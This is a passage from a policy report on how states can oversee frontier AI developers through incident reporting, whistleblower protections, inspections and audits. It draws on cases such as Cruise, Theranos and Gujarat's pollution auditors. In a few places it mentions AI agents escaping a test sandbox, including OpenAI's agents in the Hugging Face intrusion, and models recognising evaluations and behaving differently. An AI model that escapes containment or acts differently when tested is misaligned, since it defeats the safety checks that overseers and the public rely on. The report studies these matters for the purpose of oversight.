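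Cruise insisted at first that it had shown the DMV the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had meant to show officials the full video but that internet problems had interfered at some meetings. Staff had also decided to rely on the video, so they did not describe the dragging aloud, though more than 100 Cruise employees already knew about it. The firm blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators more than a plan to deceive them.

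Four agencies acted, over more than a year:

- The DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and test without a driver on 24 October 2023, citing both the danger to the public and the misrepresentation.
- The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, settled a case over the withheld information for $112,500 in June 2024.
- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened a defect investigation in October 2023, and Cruise recalled 950 cars the next month. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million because its crash reports had omitted the dragging.
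- Federal prosecutors secured a $500,000 criminal fine in November 2024, when Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

The fines add up to about $2.1 million, which is very little for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing the permits mattered far more, because Cruise could no longer run its driverless service in California. SB 53 gives no office an equivalent power over frontier developers.

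The DMV also had advantages that Cal OES lacks. The crash happened on a public street, with a victim and emergency crews at the scene, and several agencies were asking about it and could compare what Cruise had told them. Still, the DMV took days to learn the central fact of a crash it was already looking into. When an AI model escapes during a test, the developer may be the only one who knows, unless the model attacks someone who notices.

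### What companies disclose under environmental law

Cruise is a single case, remembered because it went wrong. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a larger record of companies reporting their own violations. Under its Audit Policy, the agency cuts or waives the punitive part of a penalty when a company finds its own violation, discloses it promptly (normally within 21 days) and fixes it. The company may still have to give up any money it saved by breaking the rule.

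*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that after facilities disclosed violations under this policy, regulators directed fewer enforcement resources at them. The facilities also improved their compliance and environmental performance, so the lighter scrutiny seems to have been deserved on average. This is some evidence that self-reports can help a regulator decide whom to trust. Disclosure may not have caused the improvement, because managers who volunteer a violation may already have decided to clean up.

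The violations that companies disclose may not be the ones that matter most. Pfaff and Sanchirico's *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) compared violations disclosed under the EPA's Audit Policy with those the agency found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically more minor, and they more often concerned reporting failures and less often concerned actual emissions. A regulator that relied on disclosures alone would have greatly underestimated how serious the industry's violations were.

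AI developers could behave the same way, though nobody has comparable data on them. A developer might readily report a test agent that briefly reached a website but hesitate to report one that spent days inside another company's network.

### When reports become evidence

Developers have a reason to hesitate before reporting incidents, because anything they report could help the state sue them. SB 53 keeps reports from the public but doesn't give developers immunity for what they admit or promise them a smaller penalty. OpenAI's count of more than 80 incidents became one of the main allegations against it. Another developer could conclude from this that it should publish its incidents sooner, or that it should keep fewer records or define "incident" more narrowly.

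*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that a company that cares only about cost will report a violation if the penalty for reporting it is lower than the penalty for being caught multiplied by the chance of being caught. If the chance of being caught is one third and the penalty would then be $3 million, the company will report only if the penalty for reporting is less than $1 million.

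The usual reply is that the state can keep the consequences of a reported failure severe if it punishes concealment more severely still. Suppose that a failure costs the company an amount L once the state learns of it, whether through a report or in some other way. If the company hides it, the state finds out with probability p and adds a concealment penalty C. Reporting is then cheaper when

L < p × (L + C), which means C > L × (1 − p) / p

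Suppose, for illustration, that reporting a failure would cost a company $10 million in legal penalties and lost business, and that the state discovers a third of hidden failures. For hiding the failure to cost more on average than reporting it, the penalty for concealment would have to add more than $20 million to those costs. SB 53's maximum penalty for failing to report an incident is $1 million per violation. At the same chance of discovery, that is enough only if reporting would cost the company less than $500,000.

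Companies also consider factors outside this formula. Some will report because the law requires it or because their engineers insist, and executives may fear the scandal that follows a cover-up more than any fine. Other laws could also penalize concealment, as they did for Cruise. But the calculation suggests that SB 53's penalty is too small to offset much fear of a lawsuit.

*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008), a study of the EPA's programme, found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently been inspected or faced other enforcement, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. A state could therefore be lenient with developers that report promptly and completely, while investigating hard enough that not reporting looks risky. It would have to exclude the worst conduct from this leniency, or a developer could escape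 the consequences of recklessness by confessing to it.

The state can also set a lower penalty for concealment if it is more likely to discover hidden failures. In the $10 million example, a penalty of about $1.1 million would be enough if the state discovered 90% of them. California's current maximum is close to that, but the state is very unlikely to reach 90% by reading company reports. It would need information from people who know what a company has left out, such as the 100 or more Cruise employees who knew about the dragging.

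## Employees who report wrongdoing

Employees can tell the state about failures that nobody outside the company would notice. If managers skip a safety test to meet a release date, or overrule a risk assessment, customers see nothing unusual and the published transparency report may look normal. Someone who worked on the release would know who made the decision and probably where to find the relevant emails. In its analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53, the California Senate Judiciary Committee argued similarly that the experts who build the models need protection when they warn of a risk, because the models are so complex and opaque and there is so little official oversight of their development.

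In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. By their count, employees exposed 17% of the cases, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 7%. Fraud often leaves traces in published accounts that auditors and short sellers can study, but a skipped safety test does not, so AI regulators probably depend even more on employees.

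The study covers only frauds that came to light, so it can't show how many employees knew something and kept quiet. Employees had reason to keep quiet, since 82% of the employee whistleblowers the researchers could identify had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their responsibilities change significantly.

### Whom SB 53 protects

SB 53 gives its strongest protection to "covered employees", meaning staff whose job is to judge, control or respond to the risk that a critical safety incident will happen. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, notes that this could mean a few members of a safety team or a large share of the company. The whistleblower section defines a critical safety incident slightly more broadly than the reporting rules do. It includes theft of a model's weights that causes only a loss of property, so ordinary information-security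 staff might be covered. LawAI expects the definition to cover most people whose work relates to safety, but a court may have to decide.

A covered employee may report a violation of SB 53, or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" the report, so the law still protects an honest and reasonable mistake. But the danger must meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers only events that could cause more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Few engineers could estimate the death toll of an event that has never happened. LawAI worries that the threshold will discourage reports, and notes that a risk of 49 deaths seems to fall below it.

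Employees without safety duties must rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects them when they report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. SB 53 made this older protection much more useful because it prohibits large developers from departing from their published frameworks or misleading the public about them. An engineer can therefore report that managers skipped a test if the company promised the test in its framework or claimed to have run it. If it did neither, skipping the test may not be a violation, even if it was dangerous.

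Contractors have neither protection. Legislators removed contractors from the bill before it passed, according to the California Legislature analysis, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed who was eligible. This is a serious omission, because developers often hire contractors to attack their models and look for dangerous behaviour. Employees of an outside testing company also lack both protections when they report on the developer. LawAI thinks a contractor who has long worked full-time for one developer might persuade a court to treat them as an employee, but few people would want to risk their career on that argument.

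Employees may not know whether the law covers their company. In January 2026, LawAI could name only two developers publicly known to exceed the computing threshold, OpenAI and xAI.

### Where a report can go

A covered employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or fix the problem. Cal OES is not on the list, although it receives the companies' own incident reports. Section 1102.5, which covers reports to any government agency, would still protect an employee who told Cal OES about a violation, but it might not protect one who warned the office about a catastrophic danger that broke no law.

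Journalists are not on the list either. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly accused his company and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* reports that members of Congress from both parties responded within days. SB 53's whistleblower section would not protect a current employee who did the same as Coxon. European Union rules do protect people who go public after other channels fail, according to *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report*, which the advocacy group AI Whistleblower Initiative wrote before SB 53 passed. A general accusation like Coxon's gives a state investigator little to work with. A confidential report that named a test and a date would be more useful.

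The attorney general runs a telephone hotline that covered employees may use. SB 53 sets no deadline for the office to read a report and does not require it to reply. The European rules require an acknowledgement within seven days and feedback within three months. The office may pass reports to the governor, the Legislature, federal authorities or other state agencies, and the reports are exempt from public-records requests.

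From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must also send the governor and the Legislature a yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated information. It covers only reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed, so it may omit tips from contractors. A low number of reports in the summary could mean that employees had few concerns, were afraid to report them, or sent reports that the office did not review.

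Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel inside the company. They must send the reporting employee a monthly update on any investigation and show the reports to officers and directors at least every quarter, leaving out any director accused in the report. This could fix some problems before the state needs to hear of them. But if only six people knew about a test, a detailed report on it would reveal who wrote it. LawAI also found that employees may use the channel in "good faith" but are protected from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause" for the report. A sincere employee with little evidence could therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim if the company identified and punished them.

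Employees also have to know about these routes and trust them. In early results from a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, very few insiders trusted the government to act on a report quickly and knowledgeably. The initiative did not publish percentages with these results, and people with grievances may have been more likely to respond. SB 53 does require developers to notify covered employees of their rights, either with a workplace notice or in writing every year.

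### Proving retaliation

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. They must first show that the protected report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's decision. The company then has to prove, by the tougher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have made the same decision anyway for legitimate reasons. The court can order the company to pay the employee's legal fees. It can also issue a temporary order against retaliation while the case continues, and must consider the chilling effect on other employees when deciding whether to do so.

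These rules are fairly strong for the employee, but the first step is still hard without access to the managers' messages. For example, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI said that her concerns had nothing to do with the firing and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Even if she is right, SB 53 might not help her, because child-safety concerns would rarely meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk. She would probably need to show that she had reported a violation of law.

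The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, a negligible amount for a company with $500 million in revenue. Damages from a lawsuit could be much higher.

### Broader protection in other states, and a stalled federal bill

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law. This general law is broader than California's because it protects former employees and individual contractors and covers reports of any "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", with no minimum number of deaths. Employees must usually make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for situations such as imminent danger or likely destruction of evidence. Illinois's general Whistleblower Act has also covered substantial and specific dangers since 2025.

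| Law | Who is protected | What they may report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's whistleblower section | Employees with duties relating to critical safety incidents | A danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 |
| California's general law | All employees | Violations of law |
| New York's general law | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Violations of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
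| Illinois's general law | Employees | Violations of law, or a substantial and specific danger to employees or public health or safety |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Current and former employees, independent contractors | AI security weaknesses, violations of federal law, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger |

The broader state whistleblower laws may do little to protect the employees who know most about safety failures, because state employment law generally applies where a person works. An engineer in San Francisco can't count on New York's protection just because the company also operates in New York.

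A federal law would avoid this problem. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

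Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face intrusion to illustrate the need for whistleblower protection. They think it is unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who saw beforehand that the sandbox was weak and warned a government body. In California, the answer would have depended on the employee's job. A covered employee would have had to reasonably believe that an escape could cause a catastrophe. Any other employee would have had to point to a violation, such as a departure from OpenAI's framework.

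Federal legislation could also weaken the state protections without mentioning whistleblowers. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill circulated by Anthropic that would protect whistleblowers but override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. If a federal law overrode those requirements in SB 53, breaking them would no longer violate state law, so California employees without safety duties would have much less to report under section 1102.5.

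### Contracts that keep employees quiet

Employees at AI developers can have far more to lose than a salary, because much of their pay comes as equity. While the company is private, they can usually sell that equity only when the company arranges or permits a sale, so a former employee may depend on the company's goodwill for years.

OpenAI used employees' equity to restrict what they could say after they left. Until May 2024, its exit papers asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose equity that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk. Reporting by the news site Vox, with little help from the law, led OpenAI to say that it would not cancel anyone's vested equity and to release most former employees from the promise.

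In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws were little use to them, because those laws cover illegal conduct and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

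The following month, The Washington Post reported on a complaint that whistleblowers had sent to the SEC. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements required employees to give up their right to federal whistleblower rewards and to get permission before disclosing information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. An SEC rule forbids agreements that impede reporting to the agency, even if the company never enforces them. In January 2024, the SEC fined J.P. Morgan Securities $18 million for breaking this rule through agreements it had clients sign.

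SB 53 now forbids part of what OpenAI did. A developer may not make or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from reporting to the attorney general or the other recipients listed in the law. The developer may still try to stop that employee from criticising it in a newspaper. The provision also doesn't mention former employees, so it is unclear how far it would protect someone in Kokotajlo's position who spoke to the state after leaving. Even with the ban, an employee who has signed a long confidentiality agreement may still be afraid to report, because they may not know that part of it is void and would have to pay a lawyer to find out.

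### Whether rewards bring in better reports

Some federal laws offer a reward to people who take these risks. Under the False Claims Act, a person who sues on the government's behalf over fraud against it can usually keep between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. Dyck, Morse and Zingales used this law to test whether rewards lead employees to expose fraud. Health care companies receive a lot of public money, so their employees can often claim a reward. They found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in industries where such suits were generally unavailable.

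That is a large gap, but health care may differ in other ways. Nurses and billing clerks may recognise a false bill more easily than employees elsewhere recognise false accounts. The health care figure also comes from a small number of cases. It still suggests that many employees knew about fraud and would have reported it if reporting had paid.

Critics object that rewards attract weak tips. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money collected in cases with sanctions above $1 million. In fiscal year 2024, it received about 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people, and awarded about $255 million to 47 people. The critics' concern about volume is therefore reasonable, and a high volume of tips would burden a small state office more than it does the SEC.

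The evidence on quality is more favourable. In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos used court rulings that changed how much whistleblowers could expect to gain under the False Claims Act. Stronger incentives led to more lawsuits, longer government investigations and a larger share of suits ending in settlements. If the extra suits had been mostly worthless, that share should have fallen. These cases concerned alleged fraud against the government, however, and it is easier to settle over a false invoice than over a disputed judgement about what a model might do.

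A second objection is that employees will ignore internal channels and go straight to the state for the money, but the SEC's rewards don't seem to have stopped employees from reporting internally. Losing those reports would matter. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied more than a million internal reports at American companies and found that heavier use of these systems went with fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. In several years, the SEC has reported that about three-quarters or more of the insiders who won awards had first raised the matter at work, though those who won nothing may have behaved differently. The SEC's rules encourage internal reporting by treating an employee who reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days as having reported to the SEC on the earlier date.

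Companies also worry that reports will expose their trade secrets. This matters more in AI than in most industries, because a description of a model's weakness could help a competitor or an attacker. A 2016 federal law gives people immunity under trade-secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity may not cover warnings about dangers that break no law, which SB 53 newly protects.

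There is little data on how often whistleblowers leak valuable secrets, and the known disputes are hard to judge from outside. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers for feedback, and that the company's real objection was to a memo on weak security he had sent to board members. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal. The case involved no reward, and a confidential route to a regulator might have made such a dispute less likely.

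The strongest practical objection to a state reward may be that it would be too small. SB 53 offers no reward, and its maximum penalty is $1 million. If California copied the SEC's percentages, a penalty of that size would yield a reward of between $100,000 and $300,000. Under the SEC's full rules, a single such penalty would yield nothing, because sanctions must exceed $1 million. An employee who saw a 15% chance of losing $2 million in equity by reporting would expect to lose $300,000, as much as the largest possible reward. A programme based on SB 53's penalties would therefore give few senior researchers a financial reason to report, though it might help a contractor or a junior engineer pay for a lawyer.

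Reducing what AI researchers stand to lose by speaking up may work better. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that employees filed more workplace-safety complaints when states raised unemployment benefits, which made losing a job less costly. The closest equivalent for AI researchers would be secure ownership of equity they had already earned.

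### Two complaints about Theranos

An employee's report helps only if the office that receives it acts on it. Employees of Theranos, a Californian company that claimed to run many blood tests on a few drops of blood, complained to two regulators about its laboratory. John Carreyrou, the journalist who exposed the company, describes the case in *Bad Blood* (2018).

Laboratories must take part in proficiency testing, in which an outside body sends samples and checks the results. They must handle these samples as they handle patients' blood. Theranos used its own machine, the Edison, for some patient tests, but ran the proficiency samples on ordinary commercial analysers, so the official checks did not cover the Edison. When staff also ran the samples on the Edison, the results differed.

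Tyler Shultz, a Theranos employee, noticed this. In March 2014 he wrote under a false name to New York's health department, which ran one of the proficiency testing programmes the company had used. He described the practice without naming the company. Stephanie Shulman, who directed the state's laboratory evaluation programme, replied that it sounded like "a form of PT [proficiency testing] cheating" and would violate state and federal requirements. She said he could either name the laboratory to her or file an anonymous complaint with the state's investigative unit for laboratories. He filed the complaint.

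New York's regulators had understood the problem at once, but no enforcement action against Theranos is known to have followed in 2014. Shultz also took his concerns to the chief executive, Elizabeth Holmes. Her deputy, Sunny Balwani, sent him a scornful reply, and Shultz resigned in April. Theranos went on testing patients for more than a year. When the company later suspected Shultz of talking to Carreyrou, its lawyers pursued him, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on his legal defence.

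Erika Cheung, who had worked in the laboratory and resigned at about the same time, wrote instead to CMS, the federal nursing-home regulator, which also certifies clinical laboratories. In her September 2015 letter, she named Theranos and described how it had tested patients on machines that failed their quality checks. CMS inspected the company's California laboratory that month and again in November. In January 2016 it announced that its inspectors had found an immediate danger to patients' health and safety. Theranos later voided two years of Edison results, and in July CMS revoked the laboratory's certificate and banned Holmes from owning or running a laboratory for two years.

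Cheung's complaint was probably easier to act on because it named the company and was directly about patients. She also sent it to an agency that could enter the laboratory, read its records and close it, whereas Shultz had written to a health department on the other side of the country. By September 2015 Carreyrou was close to publishing his first article on Theranos, so the complaint may not have been the only reason the agency acted quickly.

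An employee of an AI developer could send California's attorney general a letter as detailed as Cheung's, but SB 53 gives the office no inspectors to send to the company.

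## Inspections and independent audits

An examiner with access to a company can look for failures that nobody has reported, while an employee's tip covers only what that person saw. States send their own inspectors into factories and nursing homes to look for such failures, but their AI laws mostly rely on private examiners. Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor every year, and California passed two laws in September 2026 to set standards for AI auditors. That same month, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

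| | State inspection | Audit the company buys | Evaluator inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the examiner | The state | The company | Depends on the agreement, which needs the company's consent |
| Who pays | The state, from taxes or industry fees | The company | Depends on the agreement |
| What the examiner can see | Premises, records and staff, usually for a few days | Whatever falls within the audit, usually after the event | Work as it happens, as far as the agreement allows |
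| Who receives the findings | The state, which can act on them | The company first, then anyone the law names | Whoever the agreement names |

### Random inspections in California workplaces

It is hard to tell whether inspections make companies safer, because inspectors mostly visit after an accident or a complaint. The companies they visit are more dangerous than average, and their injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year even without an inspection. Between 1996 and 2006, however, California's workplace-safety agency, Cal/OSHA, also randomly selected some workplaces in hazardous industries for inspection.

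*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that Cal/OSHA had randomly chosen to inspect with 409 similar ones it had not chosen. Each pair came from the same industry and region, and all were single-site companies with at least 10 employees. The study counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of employers' injury logs, because inspectors often demand fuller logs, which can make a company look more dangerous after an inspection than before.

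Levine (2012) summarised the results in testimony to Congress. Inspected companies had 9.4% fewer injuries than the comparison group and 26% lower injury costs, and there was evidence that the improvement lasted at least five years. With average compensation costs of about $25,000 a year, a 26% cut saves about $6,600. There was no sign that inspections led to job losses or company closures, though the estimate for sales was imprecise, compatible with anything from an 8% fall to a 9% rise.

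Levine called the study a randomised controlled trial, but the federal Department of Labor rated its evidence only "moderate". The researchers had no list of the workplaces from which Cal/OSHA drew its random sample, so they built the comparison group themselves. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip selected workplaces. Still, injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, so the inspections probably caused at least part of the fall.

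The same researchers later studied federal inspections in a larger randomised trial. According to Arnold Ventures, in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, the trial covered workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) reported that each inspection cut serious injuries by about 9% over the next five years, which is close to the California result.

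These findings are a weak guide to how much inspections would reduce failures at AI developers. The California companies had about 34 employees on average, and inspectors looked for familiar hazards, such as unguarded machines, under detailed rules that the agency could enforce with fines. Injuries were also common enough to count. Researchers could not run the same study on catastrophic AI failures, because there are too few companies and too few such failures to compare.

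### Who pays the auditor in Gujarat

Illinois's audits are closer to those in the Indian state of Gujarat, which since 1996 has required industrial plants with high pollution potential to hire private auditors. The auditors check air and water pollution three times a year and send the regulator a yearly report. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor and could replace them after a year, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing a client.

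Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for two years. Their experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A control group of 240 plants kept the old system. For the other 233, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things:

- The regulator assigned each plant an auditor at random.
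- A central pool of money paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent teams repeated a random sample of the measurements. According to *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013), they re-examined 20% of the audits.
- In the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accurate reports, as the research funder 3ie describes.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. Independent measurements found that 59% did. The false readings clustered just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. IGC's *Does improved regulatory enforcement reduce industrial pollution?* describes these auditors' reports as statistically equal to the truth.

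Some auditors worked for plants in both groups, and they reported more honestly at the plants the regulator had assigned to them. Incompetence alone therefore can't explain the false reports under the old system.

Pollution also fell at the plants with the new audits, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. The reduction came mainly in water pollutants, and the dirtiest plants cut back the most. The regulator used the audit reports to enforce its limits, and the plants presumably expected it to, which would explain why accurate reports led to less pollution.

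The experiment is weaker evidence about which of the four changes mattered. If Illinois adopted random assignment but nobody re-checked the audits, Gujarat's results would be a poor guide to the outcome. Pollution is also easier to re-check than AI safety, since a second team can sample the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. Two honest auditors could disagree about whether a developer has "substantially complied" with a framework it wrote itself.

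In one respect, though, an AI audit is easier to repeat than a plant audit. The developer can keep an exact copy of the model and the test records that the first auditor examined, while a plant may be burning different fuel when the second team arrives.

### What inspectors' discretion was worth

Gujarat's regulator also sends its own inspectors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested whether more visits would catch more pollution at 960 plants. They doubled the rate of inspection at half of the plants. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random but continued to choose the other visits itself.

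In a 2014 draft of the study, the researchers reported that the extra visits raised compliance only slightly. Plants in the treatment group were more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking pollution standards, but the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters, meaning plants that emitted at least five times the legal limit.

The regulator's choices help explain this. Half of the plants normally received less than one visit a year, while those that officials expected to be dirtiest could receive ten. The regulator mostly reserved costly penalties for extreme polluters, so a random visit to an ordinary plant rarely had serious consequences. According to the same 2014 draft, the average inspection in the treatment group cost a plant about half as much as the average inspection in the control group.

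To measure the value of discretion, the researchers modeled how the regulator chose plants and how plants responded. In their simulations, inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, though this estimate depends on the model. They also found that the regulator had poor information about which plants polluted, so better monitoring would have reduced pollution further.

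Random inspections seem to have worked better in California, but Cal/OSHA drew its sample from industries it already knew to be hazardous. Its inspectors may also have been more willing to penalise ordinary violations. The later federal study supports choosing workplaces carefully. It estimated that federal inspectors could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by visiting the workplaces where inspections were likely to prevent the most.

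There are only a handful of large AI developers, so a state could inspect each one every year. Inspectors' discretion would matter more in choosing what to examine inside a company, from thousands of test runs and internal decisions. Gujarat's officials had years of experience with textile plants and still knew too little about their pollution. A new AI office would know much less about AI developers, and an inspector who chose badly could spend a week on properly documented tests and miss the one that a manager cancelled.

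### Illinois's audit and California's two laws

Illinois's audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 regulate auditors but don't require any developer to hire one. The table compares the three laws with Gujarat's experimental system, using the enacted texts from the Illinois General Assembly, GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

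| | Gujarat experiment | Illinois: SB 315 | California: SB 813 | California: AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit required? | Yes | Yes, yearly | No | No |
| Who selects the auditor | Regulator, at random | Developer | Company, if it wants an assessment | Company |
| Who pays | Central pool, fixed fee | Developer; pay cannot depend on the result | Company, at market rates; pay cannot depend on the result | Company may pay "reasonable compensation" |
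| Independence | No financial tie to the plant for the audit | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | No operational or management dependence on the company | No interest likely to impair objectivity; no auditing one's own work |
| Does anyone re-check? | Yes, a random sample | No duty to | No duty to | The state may investigate after a complaint |
| Who receives the findings | Regulator | Developer; the state and the public get a redacted copy | Not specified; the state gets a yearly report on methods | Company |

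None of these laws adopts Gujarat's reforms. Illinois bars developers from paying more for a favourable report, but a developer that dislikes the result can hire a different firm the next year. An auditor may therefore soften a finding to keep the client, even if its fee is fixed in advance. Gujarat's old system created the same conflict of interest.

The Illinois audit is also limited to compliance with the section of the law on safety frameworks, public statements and risk summaries. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in a separate section. An auditor would need to examine how the company handles incidents, because its framework must cover that, but the law doesn't expressly require the auditor to check whether the company reported every incident it should have. A federal audit regime can substitute for the state law only if it covers incident reporting, so legislators evidently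 knew how to write such a requirement.

The auditor must receive all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and may restrict note-taking. These are sensible protections against theft, but they could slow the audit and make it hard to verify later. The law requires access to "materials" but doesn't mention testing the model or interviewing staff, so a developer could try to limit the audit to documents.

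Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state emergency agency and the attorney general. The developer may redact trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would endanger security or public safety. Officials can request access to the report, but only with these redactions. The developer could therefore justify removing a finding that its security has a serious weakness. The attorney general might obtain the full report in an investigation, provided that the redacted copy gives the office a reason to open one.

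Illinois could move towards Gujarat's system by building on its current law, which already requires large developers to pay the emergency agency their share of the cost of administering it. Legislators could amend the law so that the same fees also pay for auditors whom the state assigns.

California's SB 813 gives the state more influence over who counts as a competent auditor. By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes it as a voluntary framework. Each designated organisation must report yearly on its methods and on funding changes relevant to its independence, but it need not tell the state what it found at any company. A company might still pay for an audit because, if someone sues over harm from its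 model, an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence.

AB 1405 will require auditors to register from 1 January 2029 if they audit the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. An individual auditor may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit, and anyone who held a relevant post there must wait a year before auditing it. Legislators dropped an earlier provision that barred auditors from joining the company for a year after the audit, so an auditor can seek a job there as soon as the audit ends.

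The Government Operations Agency may investigate a registered auditor after a complaint, remove it from the register and refer it to the attorney general. Complaints will probably be rare, because the auditor's report goes to the company, which is unlikely to complain that an auditor was too lenient, and outsiders may never see what the auditor missed. The auditor's employees are the most likely to complain, and the law protects them if they report misconduct. Even if complaints are rare, registration will take work. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

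### What an AI audit can establish

Auditors can answer many questions from a developer's records. If the developer promised in its framework to test, before each release, whether the model can help with biological weapons, auditors can compare the test date with the release date. They can also check who approved an exception and whether the published summary matches the raw results. With access to the model, they can repeat a sample of the tests.

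Security is also fairly easy to check. Auditors can list who has access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and try to break in. Auditors could have examined the one outside connection in OpenAI's sandbox before OpenAI's agents escaped through it. They might have missed the unknown flaw, but they could have asked what would happen if that connection failed.

It is much harder to establish that a model is safe. If a model fails to help with an attack during a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have asked in the wrong way. Someone with better tools may succeed later. The model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could already tell tests from real use much better than chance, though less well than people could.

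Audits can also miss rare failures. Suppose auditors make 3,000 independent attempts to get a model to do something dangerous and it refuses every time. They can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1%, if real users make the same kinds of attempt. If users made 10 million such attempts, a model just under that limit would still fail nearly 10,000 times. Auditors can reduce this uncertainty with more attempts, but they can't test a method of attack that nobody has thought of.

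Auditors also have no agreed standard for how safe is safe enough. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) supported third-party evaluation but acknowledged a "lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation". The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* likewise concludes that California needs to strengthen its evaluation system. An Illinois auditor can therefore say with some confidence whether a company followed its framework, but only tentatively whether following it would prevent a catastrophe.

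### Whether audits become paperwork

Critics worry that companies will learn to pass audits without becoming safer. A developer could write a safety framework that requires little, document its compliance and receive a clean report each year. The audit might even do harm if officials took the report as a reason to stop looking for problems.

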